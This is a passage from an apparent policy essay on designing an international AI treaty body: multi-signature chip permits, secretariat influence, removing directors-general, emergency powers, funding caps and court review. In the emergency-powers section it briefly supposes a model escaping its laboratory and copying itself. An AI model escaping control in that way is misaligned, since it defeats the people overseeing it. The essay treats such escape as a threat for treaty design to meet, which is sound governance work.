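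Different teams can also analyse the same data. Under the test-ban treaty, every party can obtain all the raw and processed monitoring data and ask for the secretariat's processing methods. If one state's software hid an explosion, another state's scientists could find it in the raw data. An AI treaty could not send raw data from laboratories to every government without giving away trade secrets, but teams from rival states could analyse the data separately inside the treaty body, under the same confidentiality rules.

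### Chips that need several signatures

Hardware could also enforce permits directly. The holder of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A chip could store the public keys of several parties and refuse to take part in a large training run unless enough of those parties had signed a permit. The permit would list the chips, the maximum number of calculations and an expiry date.

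If a run needs signatures from any m of n keyholders, m holders can permit it and n − m + 1 can block it. With five keys and three signatures required, any three holders can permit a run or block one. A thief who steals two keys cannot permit a run, and the system still works if two holders lose their keys or refuse to sign. Requiring four signatures would make an improper permit harder to obtain but let two holders block any run. The number of holders needed to permit a run and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so a treaty cannot raise both without adding keys. The MIRI draft's written approvals work like a system with two keys that requires both signatures, so either holder can block everything.

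The signatures would prevent any one government from issuing a permit alone and would record who approved each run. But they would not show that the holders were independent, and a government that could pressure three of the five would control the permits. They also would not show what a laboratory was training, because the chip would only count calculations.

The states would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could leave a way around the check or issue a software update that removed it. If one company held the update key, it could override all the other key holders, so updates should need the same number of signatures as permits. Several states would also have to examine the design and test chips picked at random. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex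 technologies were harder to share because explaining them could expose sensitive information, and he applied this finding to proposals for coded locks on AI similar to those on nuclear weapons.

The effect of an expired permit matters as much as the number of keys. If the chips stopped working altogether, the key holders could shut down a country's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation by the council among its possible methods for chips whose use nobody can verify. If deactivation required consensus, the United States and China could together switch off chips in France, but neither could switch off the other's. An expired permit would be safer if it stopped only large training runs and let the chips keep running approved models.

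Chips already in use do not have these locks, and a state could build new chips without them. Inspectors would still have to find and count the unlocked chips, including those in Country C's warehouse.

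## Appointing, limiting and removing the head of the secretariat

The secretariat controls the inspectors, the chip register and the monitoring data, so its head can greatly help or harm particular states. A director-general who secretly favours one country can steer inspectors away from it. One whom a powerful member can easily dismiss may do the same for that member out of fear. Making dismissal harder would protect an honest director-general from this pressure, but it would also make a biased one harder to remove.

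### How a secretariat gains power

Most treaties give the secretariat only support work, but that work brings influence. Suppose forty parties meet for a week to decide whether to lower the compute threshold. The secretariat has spent six months on a 200-page paper that recommends one number and rejects two others in an annex. A delegate from a small country can propose a fourth number, but she has nobody to work out its effects, so she ends up arguing about the one the secretariat recommended.

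The secretariat also arranges the timetable, and an item scheduled for the last afternoon may never reach a vote. It often chooses the experts too. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general selects the members of the committee that advises on emergencies. Delegates tend to change posts every few years, while the secretariat keeps the files and remembers what each government said last time.

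The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues adds formal powers to these. The technical body keeps a list of permitted training methods, and any run above 10^22 calculations may use only those. The director-general can create and disband technical divisions and allow exceptions for activities he or she considers safe, even above the 10^24 limit. The United States and China can veto such decisions, but only if they notice them, and there might be hundreds of technical changes a year.

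A treaty can reduce this influence by letting any party add an agenda item and by requiring the secretariat to publish the options it rejected. A small research staff that works for the delegates, like those in many parliaments, would help more, because delegates can make little use of a right to propose alternatives if they lack the means to develop them.

### Michael Lodge and the Seabed Authority

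The International Seabed Authority regulates seabed mining in international waters. Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, led it for two four-year terms. According to Mongabay's *Brazil's Carvalho to lead ISA following predecessor's controversial term* (2024), critics accused him of siding with mining companies despite the secretariat's duty to stay neutral.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority charged with protecting it* (2022) that some former employees and campaign groups thought the authority was too accommodating to the companies it regulated, and that its auditors had raised concerns about financial controls. Lipton (2024) reported that environmentalists argued Lodge had worked behind the scenes with contractors to get mining started sooner. In May 2024 a former senior executive complained to the UN that Lodge and his top deputy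 had misused the agency's funds.

The authority disputed the Los Angeles Times' findings through a lawyer, and its secretariat later issued a press release denying misconduct. A more general defence is that the authority's founding treaty requires it to organise mining as well as control it. Its head therefore has to deal with mining companies, and frequent contact with them does not prove capture.

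Lodge wanted a third term, which the rules allowed. Britain had become more sceptical of deep-sea mining and did not nominate him, so Kiribati did, according to Southern Fried Science's *Election of ISA Secretary-General mired by accusations of bribery and corruption*. His opponent was Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who wanted the authority to finish its rules before it approved any mining. She said Kiribati's ambassador had tried to bribe her to withdraw. The ambassador said he had only suggested that she step aside, and Lodge denied any involvement (Mining Weekly's *The future of deep sea mining hinges on a contentious election*). Each camp also accused the other of offering to pay delegates' travel costs, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fight over seabed agency leadership turns nasty* (2024).

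On 2 August 2024 the members elected Carvalho by 79 votes to 34 in a secret ballot. The vote removed Lodge but did not settle whether the accusations were true. Many members may simply have preferred Carvalho's policy. ABC News' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining* reported that 32 states wanted at least a temporary halt to deep-sea mining.

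Carvalho promised to investigate her predecessor, Lodge, for corruption in his dealings with contractors (E&E News' *Seabed mining leader vows to investigate predecessor*). She had just beaten him in a bitter election, which made her a poor choice to investigate him. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, found no mechanism for an independent investigation, so neither Lodge nor his critics had a way to establish whether the allegations were true.

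A secretariat can drift from its instructions without any scandal, as a smaller case at the International Seabed Authority shows. The Authority's *MSG Annual Report Closing Remarks Item Number 9* (2026) explains that from 2022 to 2024 the secretariat did not pay into a partnership fund on the schedule the assembly had set, because it wanted to preserve the invested capital. It met the fund's needs in other ways. The audits reflected this, and the finance committee accepted it. Carvalho's administration paid the outstanding $1.2 million in 2025. Nothing here suggests dishonesty, but for three years the secretariat departed from the assembly's decision with only a committee's acceptance.

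### José Bustani and the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had the opposite problem. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year early, the parties renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign.

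Bustani refused, and the United States put a motion of no confidence in him to the Executive Council. The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that 17 members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called for a special session of the conference of all parties, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions and two states absent.

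Bustani's opponents won because the conference ignored abstentions. They had 87% of the votes that counted, although they were fewer than half of the hundred states. Under the council's rule, they would have needed 67 votes.

The American representative accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, destroying staff morale and betraying the parties' trust. The only reason given in the decision was "lack of confidence". Bustani has long said the real reason was Iraq. He was trying to bring it into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, has said the reason was incompetence.

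Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued that the parties had given in to an American threat to withhold money. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. It also argued that a director-general who had lost the members' confidence endangered the organisation, and that the members had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate.

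In July 2003 the tribunal ruled for Bustani. It held that dismissing an international official is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. A fixed term protects the head's independence, so the parties could not end it at will. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. It did not decide whether he had managed the OPCW well.

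The United States still got the change of director-general it wanted. The OPCW found a replacement within about two months of dismissing Bustani, the ruling came almost 15 months after the dismissal, and he did not ask for his job back. His successors knew that a determined member could have them removed at the cost of a few years' pay.

The members' argument also has some merit. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation has a dual position and is not only an employee. A director-general has to persuade governments to open their factories or data centres, and may be unable to do so if half of them refuse to cooperate. But if a loss of confidence is sufficient grounds for dismissal, a powerful member can create those grounds by refusing to cooperate.

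### Terms and candidates

A head who wants another term has a reason to please anyone who can block it. In 1996, 14 of the UN Security Council's 15 members supported a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed it. The MIRI draft allows one renewal after four years, so its director-general would serve the first term knowing that the United States or China could prevent a second.

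A single six-year term would remove that pressure and the temptation to campaign with the agency's money. But members could not reward good work with a second term, and a mediocre head would stay two years longer than under a four-year term. The head may also start looking for another job in the fifth year, so the waiting periods for treaty officials who move to laboratories should apply to the head as well.

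Any party should be able to nominate anyone, so that critics of the host states can stand, as can candidates whose own governments have turned against them, as Lodge did. Candidates should publish their plans and the sources of their campaign money. If the treaty's regular budget pays for one delegate from each poor member to attend, nobody else has an excuse to pay for those delegates' travel. A secret ballot protects small states from retaliation, but it also hides bought votes, so campaign money should be strictly controlled.

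Elections also need a fallback in case nobody wins. The WTO chooses its head by consensus, and in 2020 the United States opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the candidate with the widest support. Third World Network noted that the United States dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden's election, and the post stayed empty for six months. An AI treaty could require repeated ballots until one candidate has a majority, and put a deputy from a different country in charge until then.

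### Grounds and majorities for removal

A treaty should list the grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct, taking instructions from a government or company, incapacity, and repeated refusal to carry out the assembly's decisions. An independent panel of three would hear the accusation and the defence within 60 days. The parties could vote on removal only if the panel found that one of the grounds applied.

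The majority required for removal can be set too high or too low. If removal took two-thirds of all members, a treaty with forty parties would need 27 votes, and 14 states could keep a corrupt director-general in office by abstaining. The Seabed Authority has 168 member states and the EU as a member, so the same rule would require 113 votes, the total that Carvalho and Lodge received between them. Once an independent panel has found misconduct, a majority of all members, or 21 of the forty, is probably enough. Because abstentions would count against removal, a campaign like the one against Bustani would have failed under this rule even without the panel.

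The MIRI draft lists no grounds for recalling the director-general. If a recall needs consensus, as most council decisions do, the United States could not remove a director-general over China's objection. This would be better protection than Bustani had, but either country could also block the recall of a director-general who had been hiding its violations.

Strict rules on removal mean that members must keep a merely disappointing head until the term ends. That is a reason to limit the term to six years, but not a good reason to let members dismiss the head at will.

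### The staff and an inspector-general

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the test-ban treaty, forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government. They answer only to the conference and the council. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which prevents anyone from becoming entrenched but means that many go back to work for their own governments. An AI treaty could offer longer contracts to inspectors and legal staff, and require a board to approve dismissals so that the director-general could not fire a critic unilaterally.

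Someone must also be able to investigate the director-general. An inspector-general who reports to the director-general can deal with false expense claims by junior staff, but not with a director-general who is protecting a laboratory. WHO's Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee is a partial model. It reviews the organization's emergency work, advises its director-general and reports its findings to the assembly of member states.

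Under an AI treaty, the assembly should appoint an inspector-general for one term and set a separate budget for the office. Staff, laboratories and governments could complain to it directly. Its reports would go to all parties at the same time, with the director-general's reply attached, so that nobody could soften or delay them. Because an inspector-general could also be captured, or use leaks to undermine an honest director-general, the office should be able to investigate and publish, but not to suspend anyone or change a decision.

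### Declaring a health emergency

Emergencies are the hardest case, because an AI incident may leave no time for a vote and someone has to be able to act before one is held. A large chip cluster can pass a training limit in little more than a day, and a model that escapes a laboratory's control can copy itself much faster.

Under WHO's International Health Regulations, whose amended text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He or she consults the affected states, but the process continues without their consent if they have not agreed within 48 hours. A committee of experts advises the director-general, who then issues temporary recommendations. These expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, and cannot last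 beyond the second annual assembly after the declaration.

In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, with eleven members against and three in favour. By the next meeting, on 21 July, reported cases had grown from about 3,000 to well over 14,000, and the members still could not agree, with nine against and six in favour. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. He said at the press conference that he had acted as a "tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022).

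In July 2022, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared monkeypox an international emergency, although nine members of the emergency committee opposed this and only six supported it. No director-general had declared an emergency without the committee's support before. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. Tedros said that the committee only gives advice and that he was responsible for deciding whether to accept it. The decision was easier to defend because WHO checked the experts for conflicts of interest and published the reasons on both sides, so anyone who disagreed could see what he had known (WHO 2022).

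In May 2026 Tedros went further. After consulting the health ministers of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, he declared an emergency over Ebola in both countries before any committee had met. According to WHO (2026), there were 51 confirmed cases in Congo and almost 600 suspected ones, and no approved vaccine for that species of the virus. The committee met two days later and agreed. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets out the recommendations that followed on 22 May.

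Acting early and consulting afterwards worked well in that case, but it is more dangerous under an AI treaty that can bind a laboratory to stop its work. WHO can only make recommendations, which a government can ignore if it thinks the director-general is wrong.

### Thirty days under the MIRI draft

If waiting would create a security risk, the MIRI draft lets its director-general immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the limits on research. Each change is binding but expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

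Suppose researchers find a training method that gets the same ability from a tenth of the calculations. On 1 March the director-general lowers the limit from 10^24 calculations to 10^23. An American laboratory has planned a run of 5 × 10^23 calculations, which is now illegal. On 31 March the old limit returns unless both the United States and China agree to keep the new one. The United States can say that it needs more time, without disputing the evidence or even voting no, and the laboratory can start its run in April.

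The measure might not last that long, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions and the draft does not exempt emergency changes. Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions must survive such a veto.

The power is also too wide because the draft does not require emergency changes to make the limits stricter. If a director-general raised the threshold, 10,000 chips could do about 2.6 × 10^25 calculations in thirty days, 26 times the normal limit. A model trained in that time would still exist after the change expired. The draft also does not forbid the director-general from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day.

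Automatic expiry lets an official act fast without becoming a legislator, which is a reasonable aim. The weakness is that only the two governments whose laboratories are most likely to want a measure to end can extend it.

### A safer sequence

The treaty should define the events that allow emergency action. These could include a model running outside its laboratory's control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, strong evidence from tests that a model can help build a biological weapon, and a discovery that makes the current threshold clearly too high. "A security risk" is too vague as a trigger, since almost any advance in AI could count as one.

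The director-general should be able only to pause a run, seal equipment or lower a threshold, and never to raise a limit or change anyone's votes. The chair of the scientific panel would also have to sign each order, but if the chair could not be reached within six hours, the director-general could act alone for three days. If the danger comes from a method that several laboratories use, the pause should cover all of them. Otherwise, a captured director-general could stop one company while its rival caught up.

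With the forty parties and nine-member council used in earlier examples, the rest could work as follows.

| When | Who acts | What they can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Director-general | Send the evidence to the council and a summary to all parties | The measure ends |
| Days 1 to 30 | Council | Cancel the measure with six votes | The measure continues |
| By day 30 | Council | Extend it once, for up to 90 days, with five votes | The measure ends |
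| By day 120 | Assembly | Make a lower threshold permanent by a double majority | The old threshold returns |
| Within 90 days of the end | Inspector-general | Publish a review | The assembly appoints someone else to do it |

A state could not vote on a pause at its own laboratory. The director-general could not repeat a measure without new evidence. Five of the nine members would have to withhold their support to end a lower threshold on day 30, compared with one of two under the MIRI draft.

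This sequence can still fail, because a justified measure will lapse after a month if five council members are friendly to the laboratories. Letting the measure continue until somebody cancels it would avoid that, but one official could then impose a lasting rule that only six votes could undo. Expiry is the better default as long as inspectors can use the thirty days to secure the weights and find out what happened.

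The review should check whether the evidence met the conditions for emergency action and who gained from the action. If the evidence fell short, the treaty organisation could compensate the laboratory. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, leaving 10,000 chips idle for thirty days would cost about $22 million. The organisation could afford that, but the money would not make up for a lost lead over competitors.

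Failures to act need the same scrutiny. In 2014 WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak, and an independent panel later criticised the delay. A director-general who fears a powerful member is more likely to do nothing than to overreach. The scientific panel, the chief inspector or any five parties should therefore be able to request emergency action, and the director-general should have to either act or refuse with written reasons within 24 hours.

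## Funding the treaty without obeying its donors

Even a director-general whom no member can dismiss at will needs money to pay the inspectors, so members can still apply pressure by threatening to withhold it, as in the threat José Bustani described.

Treaty bodies get most of their money from assessed contributions, which parties owe under a fixed scale usually based on national income, and voluntary contributions, which are gifts. A donor can earmark a gift so that the body may spend it only on a named purpose.

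### How a donor gains control

The simplest way for a donor to pressure the treaty body is to threaten to leave or stop paying. A donor can also earmark its gifts so that only the work it likes grows. It can lend staff while still paying their salaries, as governments did with the UNSCOM inspectors in Iraq, and recall them when it is displeased.

A donor can give equipment instead of cash. Suppose a treaty body needs 1,000 chips to test models. Renting them for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $26 million, and a cloud company might offer them free. The accounts would show no gift of money, but the company could see how heavily the body was testing and ask for the chips back at any time. Buying 1,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices would have cost about $31 million, little more than a year's rent, although the body would also have had to pay for a building and electricity.

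Governments, foundations and companies pose different risks as donors. A government can use its money to support its vote, or its vote to support its money. A foundation has no vote, but it can stop giving without breaking any obligation. A company may be paying the people who inspect it. These categories can overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

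WHO gets little money directly from companies. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, found that companies gave 1% of its voluntary income in 2020 and philanthropies 17%. They also point out that some donors, such as the Gates Foundation, fund WHO both directly and through the vaccine alliance Gavi. A separate charity, the WHO Foundation, has raised money for WHO since 2020. Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, describe fears that it would accept gifts from companies with a conflict of interest. An AI treaty body would probably attract more company money than WHO does, because the companies it regulates own the equipment it needs.

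### Who pays for WHO

In the 1970s member states' dues, called assessed contributions, made up about three-quarters of WHO's revenue. Member states stopped raising dues in real terms in the early 1980s, and from 1993 they no longer adjusted them for inflation. Voluntary contributions filled the gap, and in 2024 and 2025 they came to $5.9 billion, or 83% of revenue, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). Most of this money is earmarked.

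In 2022 WHO's members agreed to reverse the trend by raising the share of the budget that dues cover. Dues covered only 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21, and WHO says they are to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. The members have since approved two 20% increases in dues. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*, dues cover 40% of the 2026–27 core budget.

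That figure makes the change look larger than it is. WHO cut its planned core budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the same dues would have covered about 32% of the original plan. The core budget also excludes polio and emergency appeals. With those included, the target is $6.2 billion, and dues would cover about 27% of it.

Raising dues is hard because the states that already pay the most would bear most of the increase. At a meeting of WHO's board, China was one of two countries that opposed the second rise, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. China's delegate cited the sluggish world economy.

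### The American withdrawal

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete a year later. The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, but some programmes relied on it far more. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the country paid for 34% of emergency work in 2024–25, about half of the tuberculosis programmes and 75% of those for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. WHO expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. Germany, Britain and other donors were also cutting their aid, so the American decision does not explain the whole loss. The United States also recalled the experts it had lent to WHO.

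Dues did not fully protect WHO. It judged that the United States was unlikely to pay what it owed, and cut its expected income from dues for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million, a fall of 23%. WHO has questioned whether a state can complete its withdrawal without settling its debts, but it has no way to collect them.

The higher dues from other members saved about 600 posts, Tedros, the director-general, said in *WHO Director-General's opening remarks* (2026). A promised gift may be less dependable. In May 2025, China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but the Taiwanese news report *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) found no record of any payment 17 months later. China now pays the most in dues, although The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported that its voluntary gifts remained low in 2025.

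WHO could also become more independent of its donors by doing less. Indonesia's health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, who is a candidate to lead WHO, argued in CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026) that it should reconsider its priorities instead of chasing replacement funding. But an AI treaty body that shrank in the same way might no longer be able to inspect every country it needed to.

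### Whether donors changed WHO's priorities

The Gates Foundation is now WHO's largest single funder. It provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, but 56.5% of WHO's polio eradication funding in 2022 and 2023, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* describes a study of all 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that the foundation made to WHO from 2000 to 2024. Almost 60% of the money went to polio and 0.7% to strengthening health systems. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

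The researchers conclude that earmarked gifts skew WHO's work towards what donors favour. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer, told Undark (2025) that the foundation "tends to set the global health agenda for much of what WHO does". But the grants don't show what WHO would have done without the foundation's money.

The usual reply is that the money paid for work that would not otherwise have existed. WHO says its collaboration with the foundation has saved millions of lives, and the foundation says it hopes its share will shrink as governments pay more. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) gives the reply some support. They found that core funding of development organisations had stayed roughly stable since 1990 while earmarked funding grew, so the gifts mostly added to the total. If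 WHO followed the same pattern, the polio money would not have gone to hospitals instead.

Extra money can still cause problems. Heinzel and colleagues also compared 7,571 projects at five development lenders, including the World Bank, and found that earmarked projects performed worse than similar ones paid for from core funds. They attribute this to the time staff spend raising money and reporting to donors. Generous gifts may also have made it easier for WHO's members to leave their dues frozen, though the researchers who studied the Gates grants blame the members for the freeze.

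It is harder to show that donors changed WHO's advice. *Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, an interview study of WHO's malaria guidelines, reports that one philanthropic organisation paid for more than half of the malaria programme's operating budget and funded some of its key posts. Interviewees inside and outside WHO denied that donors directly influenced its policy decisions, though one described how they could do so indirectly. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, however, reports that member states that contribute a lot have actively opposed WHO guidelines on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes.

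Donors have clearly affected how much of each kind of work WHO does, but the evidence that they shaped its findings is weaker. For an AI treaty, influence over the amount of each kind of work would be enough to cause trouble. Suppose Country B gives $10 million for inspections of data centres in Country D, its rival. The money all adds to the existing budget and the inspectors are honest, but they now visit D twice as often as any other country, which burdens D. The defence that gifts pay for extra work is therefore much weaker for inspections than for vaccines.

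### Two budgets of $200 million

A treaty body might have $200 million a year and spend $60 million of it on inspections. If all its income comes from assessed contributions and the largest payer gives 22%, that payer's departure would cut the inspection budget by 22%, assuming the body spreads the cuts evenly. If a donor instead gives 20% of the total but earmarks all of it for inspections, its departure would remove $40 million, or two thirds of the inspection budget, unless the body replaced the money.

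| | Design one | Design two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total income | 22% | 20% |
| Total lost if the payer leaves | $44 million | $40 million |
| Lost from inspections | $13.2 million | $40 million |
| Left for inspections | $46.8 million | $20 million |

The second donor gives less but can take away two-thirds of the inspection budget.

Inspections lose the full $40 million in design two only if the body cannot move money from elsewhere. If it could spread the loss evenly, inspections would have $48 million, slightly more than in design one. But this would mean taking $28 million from other work, some of which may also have earmarked funding, and the assembly might take months to agree. A drafter should therefore check each donor's share of every important programme, and how quickly the director-general can move money between programmes.

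### Caps and reserves

WHO caps any one state's dues at 22% of the total, the share the United States paid for many years. The cap does not cover gifts. An AI treaty could cap everything a donor gives, including money sent through other organisations and donated chips valued at their market price. It could apply the cap to each core programme as well as to the whole budget.

A lower cap gives more protection but shifts costs to smaller members. If two of forty parties each paid 22% of the $200 million, the other 38 would pay $112 million, an average of about $2.9 million each. With a 10% cap, those 38 would pay $160 million, an average of about $4.2 million each. If one of the two largest payers then left, inspections would lose $6 million, compared with $13.2 million under the 22% cap.

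A reserve fund gives the body time to adjust to a lost contribution. In design one, $44 million would replace the largest payer's contribution for a year. If the parties paid an extra 5% on their dues, they would take more than four years to save that much, so the reserve has to start before anyone threatens to leave. The treaty should let the director-general draw on it only when a payment is missing. Otherwise, a deficit in an ordinary year could use it up. If a departing state also had to give a year's notice and keep paying during that year, the others would have two years to agree on new dues. The reserve would not help much if they refused to pay more.

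### A levy on chips

A treaty can also charge the industry a levy instead of relying on donations. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay directly into an international fund that compensates the victims of tanker spills. Each company's payment depends on how much oil it receives. If companies bought $100 billion of AI chips in a year, a 0.2% levy on those purchases would cover the whole $200 million budget.

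Income from a levy on chip sales could be unstable. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received 2% of the carbon credits issued under a UN scheme. When the price of the credits collapsed, the fund came to depend mainly on voluntary donations. Chip sales could also fall sharply, so the levy needs a reserve and dues that rise if the levy brings in too little.

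A levy on large training runs would be worse than a levy on chips. It would raise almost nothing if the treaty banned most such runs, and the treaty body, like auditors paid a fee for each run, would have a reason to approve more. A levy on chips would create a weaker form of this incentive, because the body would gain from a growing industry. The assembly could reduce that incentive by setting the budget first and then adjusting the rate to match.

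Most of the largest buyers of AI chips are American, so the United States might forbid them to pay the levy, or collect it itself and withhold it. A treaty could bar licenses for training runs on chips whose owners had not paid. That would pressure the companies, but it could not stop a government that was ready to break the treaty altogether.

### Keeping gifts away from inspectors

If the treaty banned earmarking for core functions, donors could earmark money for training courses or poor countries' travel, but not for inspections, legal work or emergencies. The ban should also cover staff, because influence at WHO comes through secondments and senior appointments as well as money, as Third World Network points out. The treaty body could still borrow an expert if it paid the salary itself and the lender could not recall the expert during an inspection.

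Under the ban, the body in design two would refuse the $40 million. If it still spent 30% of its income on inspections, its inspection budget would fall from $60 million a year to $48 million. A donor could fairly say that the body was giving up a fifth of its inspections to avoid a threat that nobody had made. The loss is worth accepting if the parties then raise their dues, and harder to defend if they do not. As a compromise, the body could accept a gift for inspections if the donor had no say over which sites the inspectors visited and paid for five years in advance, so that the donor had nothing to withhold until the money was nearly gone.

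### Equal seats and paid seats

Donors have less control if others share the decision on how to spend the money. Under the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, richer countries pay on a scale based on the UN's scale of assessments. A committee of 14 approves the spending, with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If it cannot reach consensus, it decides by the same kind of double majority that the protocol uses for adjustments. When all 14 vote, approval takes ten votes, including at least four from each group, so the donors can block a project but cannot approve one alone. A donor may count its own bilateral projects towards up to 20% of what it owes.

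This arrangement would suit a fund that helped poorer parties train regulators or send delegates to meetings. It would suit inspections poorly, because the largest contributors would probably also host the largest data centres, and half the seats would let them underfund the inspectors. The whole assembly should set the inspection budget, and if it cannot agree, the previous year's budget should continue, adjusted for inflation.

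The Board of Peace sells exemptions from its three-year membership limit for more than $1 billion each. Just Security notes that all the board's funding is voluntary and may come from organisations and "other sources" as well as states, so companies could also pay under the charter.

The advantage of a large payment in advance is that the donor cannot threaten to withhold it later. A billion dollars would run the treaty body in the example for five years. But it is more than a third of Lesotho's annual economic output. At that price, rich states could buy permanent seats, while poor ones would have to ask the chairman to renew theirs. A treaty can accept money in advance from any party without offering a longer term, an extra vote or anything else in return.

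## Giving courts power to review decisions

Well-funded inspectors can still make mistakes, and an honest director-general can stop a training run on poor evidence. A state or laboratory harmed by such a mistake needs someone to complain to other than the body that made it. Designers of AI institutions have given little attention to this need. *International AI Institutions*, a review of the literature, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, none of which is a court.

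A court can rule that a treaty body exceeded its powers, that a state broke the treaty, or that a person or company was treated unlawfully. A 1960 case shows why the first kind of ruling matters. The treaty of the UN's shipping organisation reserved at least eight of the 14 seats on its safety committee for the largest ship-owning nations. The organisation's assembly left out Liberia and Panama, which had the third and eighth largest registered fleets, because foreigners owned most of those ships. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised by nine votes to five that the assembly had broken the treaty. The opinion was not binding, but the members dissolved the committee and elected a new one. If an AI treaty gives host states separate votes, its parties will have a similar argument over which states count as hosts.

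### Kadi and the UN's asset freeze

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member then had to freeze his money, and the EU did so through its own regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. He could not complain to the Security Council, because individuals have no standing there. From 2002 he could ask his own government to take up his case with the government that had proposed listing him, but this did not help people whose governments were reluctant to do so.

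Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 a lower court rejected his case, holding that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had made compulsory. The EU's top court overturned that decision on 3 September 2008. *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008) explains that the judges were reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution behind it. They accepted that the EU could freeze his money without warning, since he might otherwise have moved it. But the EU then had to give him its reasons as soon as possible and let him answer them, and it did neither.

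The judges annulled the freeze on Kadi's funds but left it in force for up to three months. Ending it immediately would have let him move his money before the EU could correct its procedure, and the judges thought the freeze might still prove justified. The EU then gave him a summary of its reasons and froze his money again.

The judgment raised fears that European states would stop carrying out UN listings and that other states would then take the listings less seriously, according to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025). A court was never a realistic prospect, according to *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021). In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list and recommend whether to remove them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone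 takes effect unless all fifteen Council members reject it, which has never happened. The UN removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review, eleven years after listing him.

Biersteker and van den Herik count 51 court challenges to UN listings since 2000. People on the al-Qaeda list can take their case to an ombudsperson, and none of them has gone to court since 2016. All 17 challenges since 2017 came from people under other UN sanctions, who don't have that option. This suggests that a fair procedure inside a treaty body keeps cases out of national courts. An AI treaty would benefit from such a procedure, because courts in forty countries could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same pause.

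The ombudsperson is still weaker than a court. The office covered only about 40% of UN listings in 2024, and the Security Council can end it by not renewing its mandate. According to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Counter-Terrorism*, the current mandate runs until June 2027. Any permanent member could veto the next renewal.

### Which court, and who can use it

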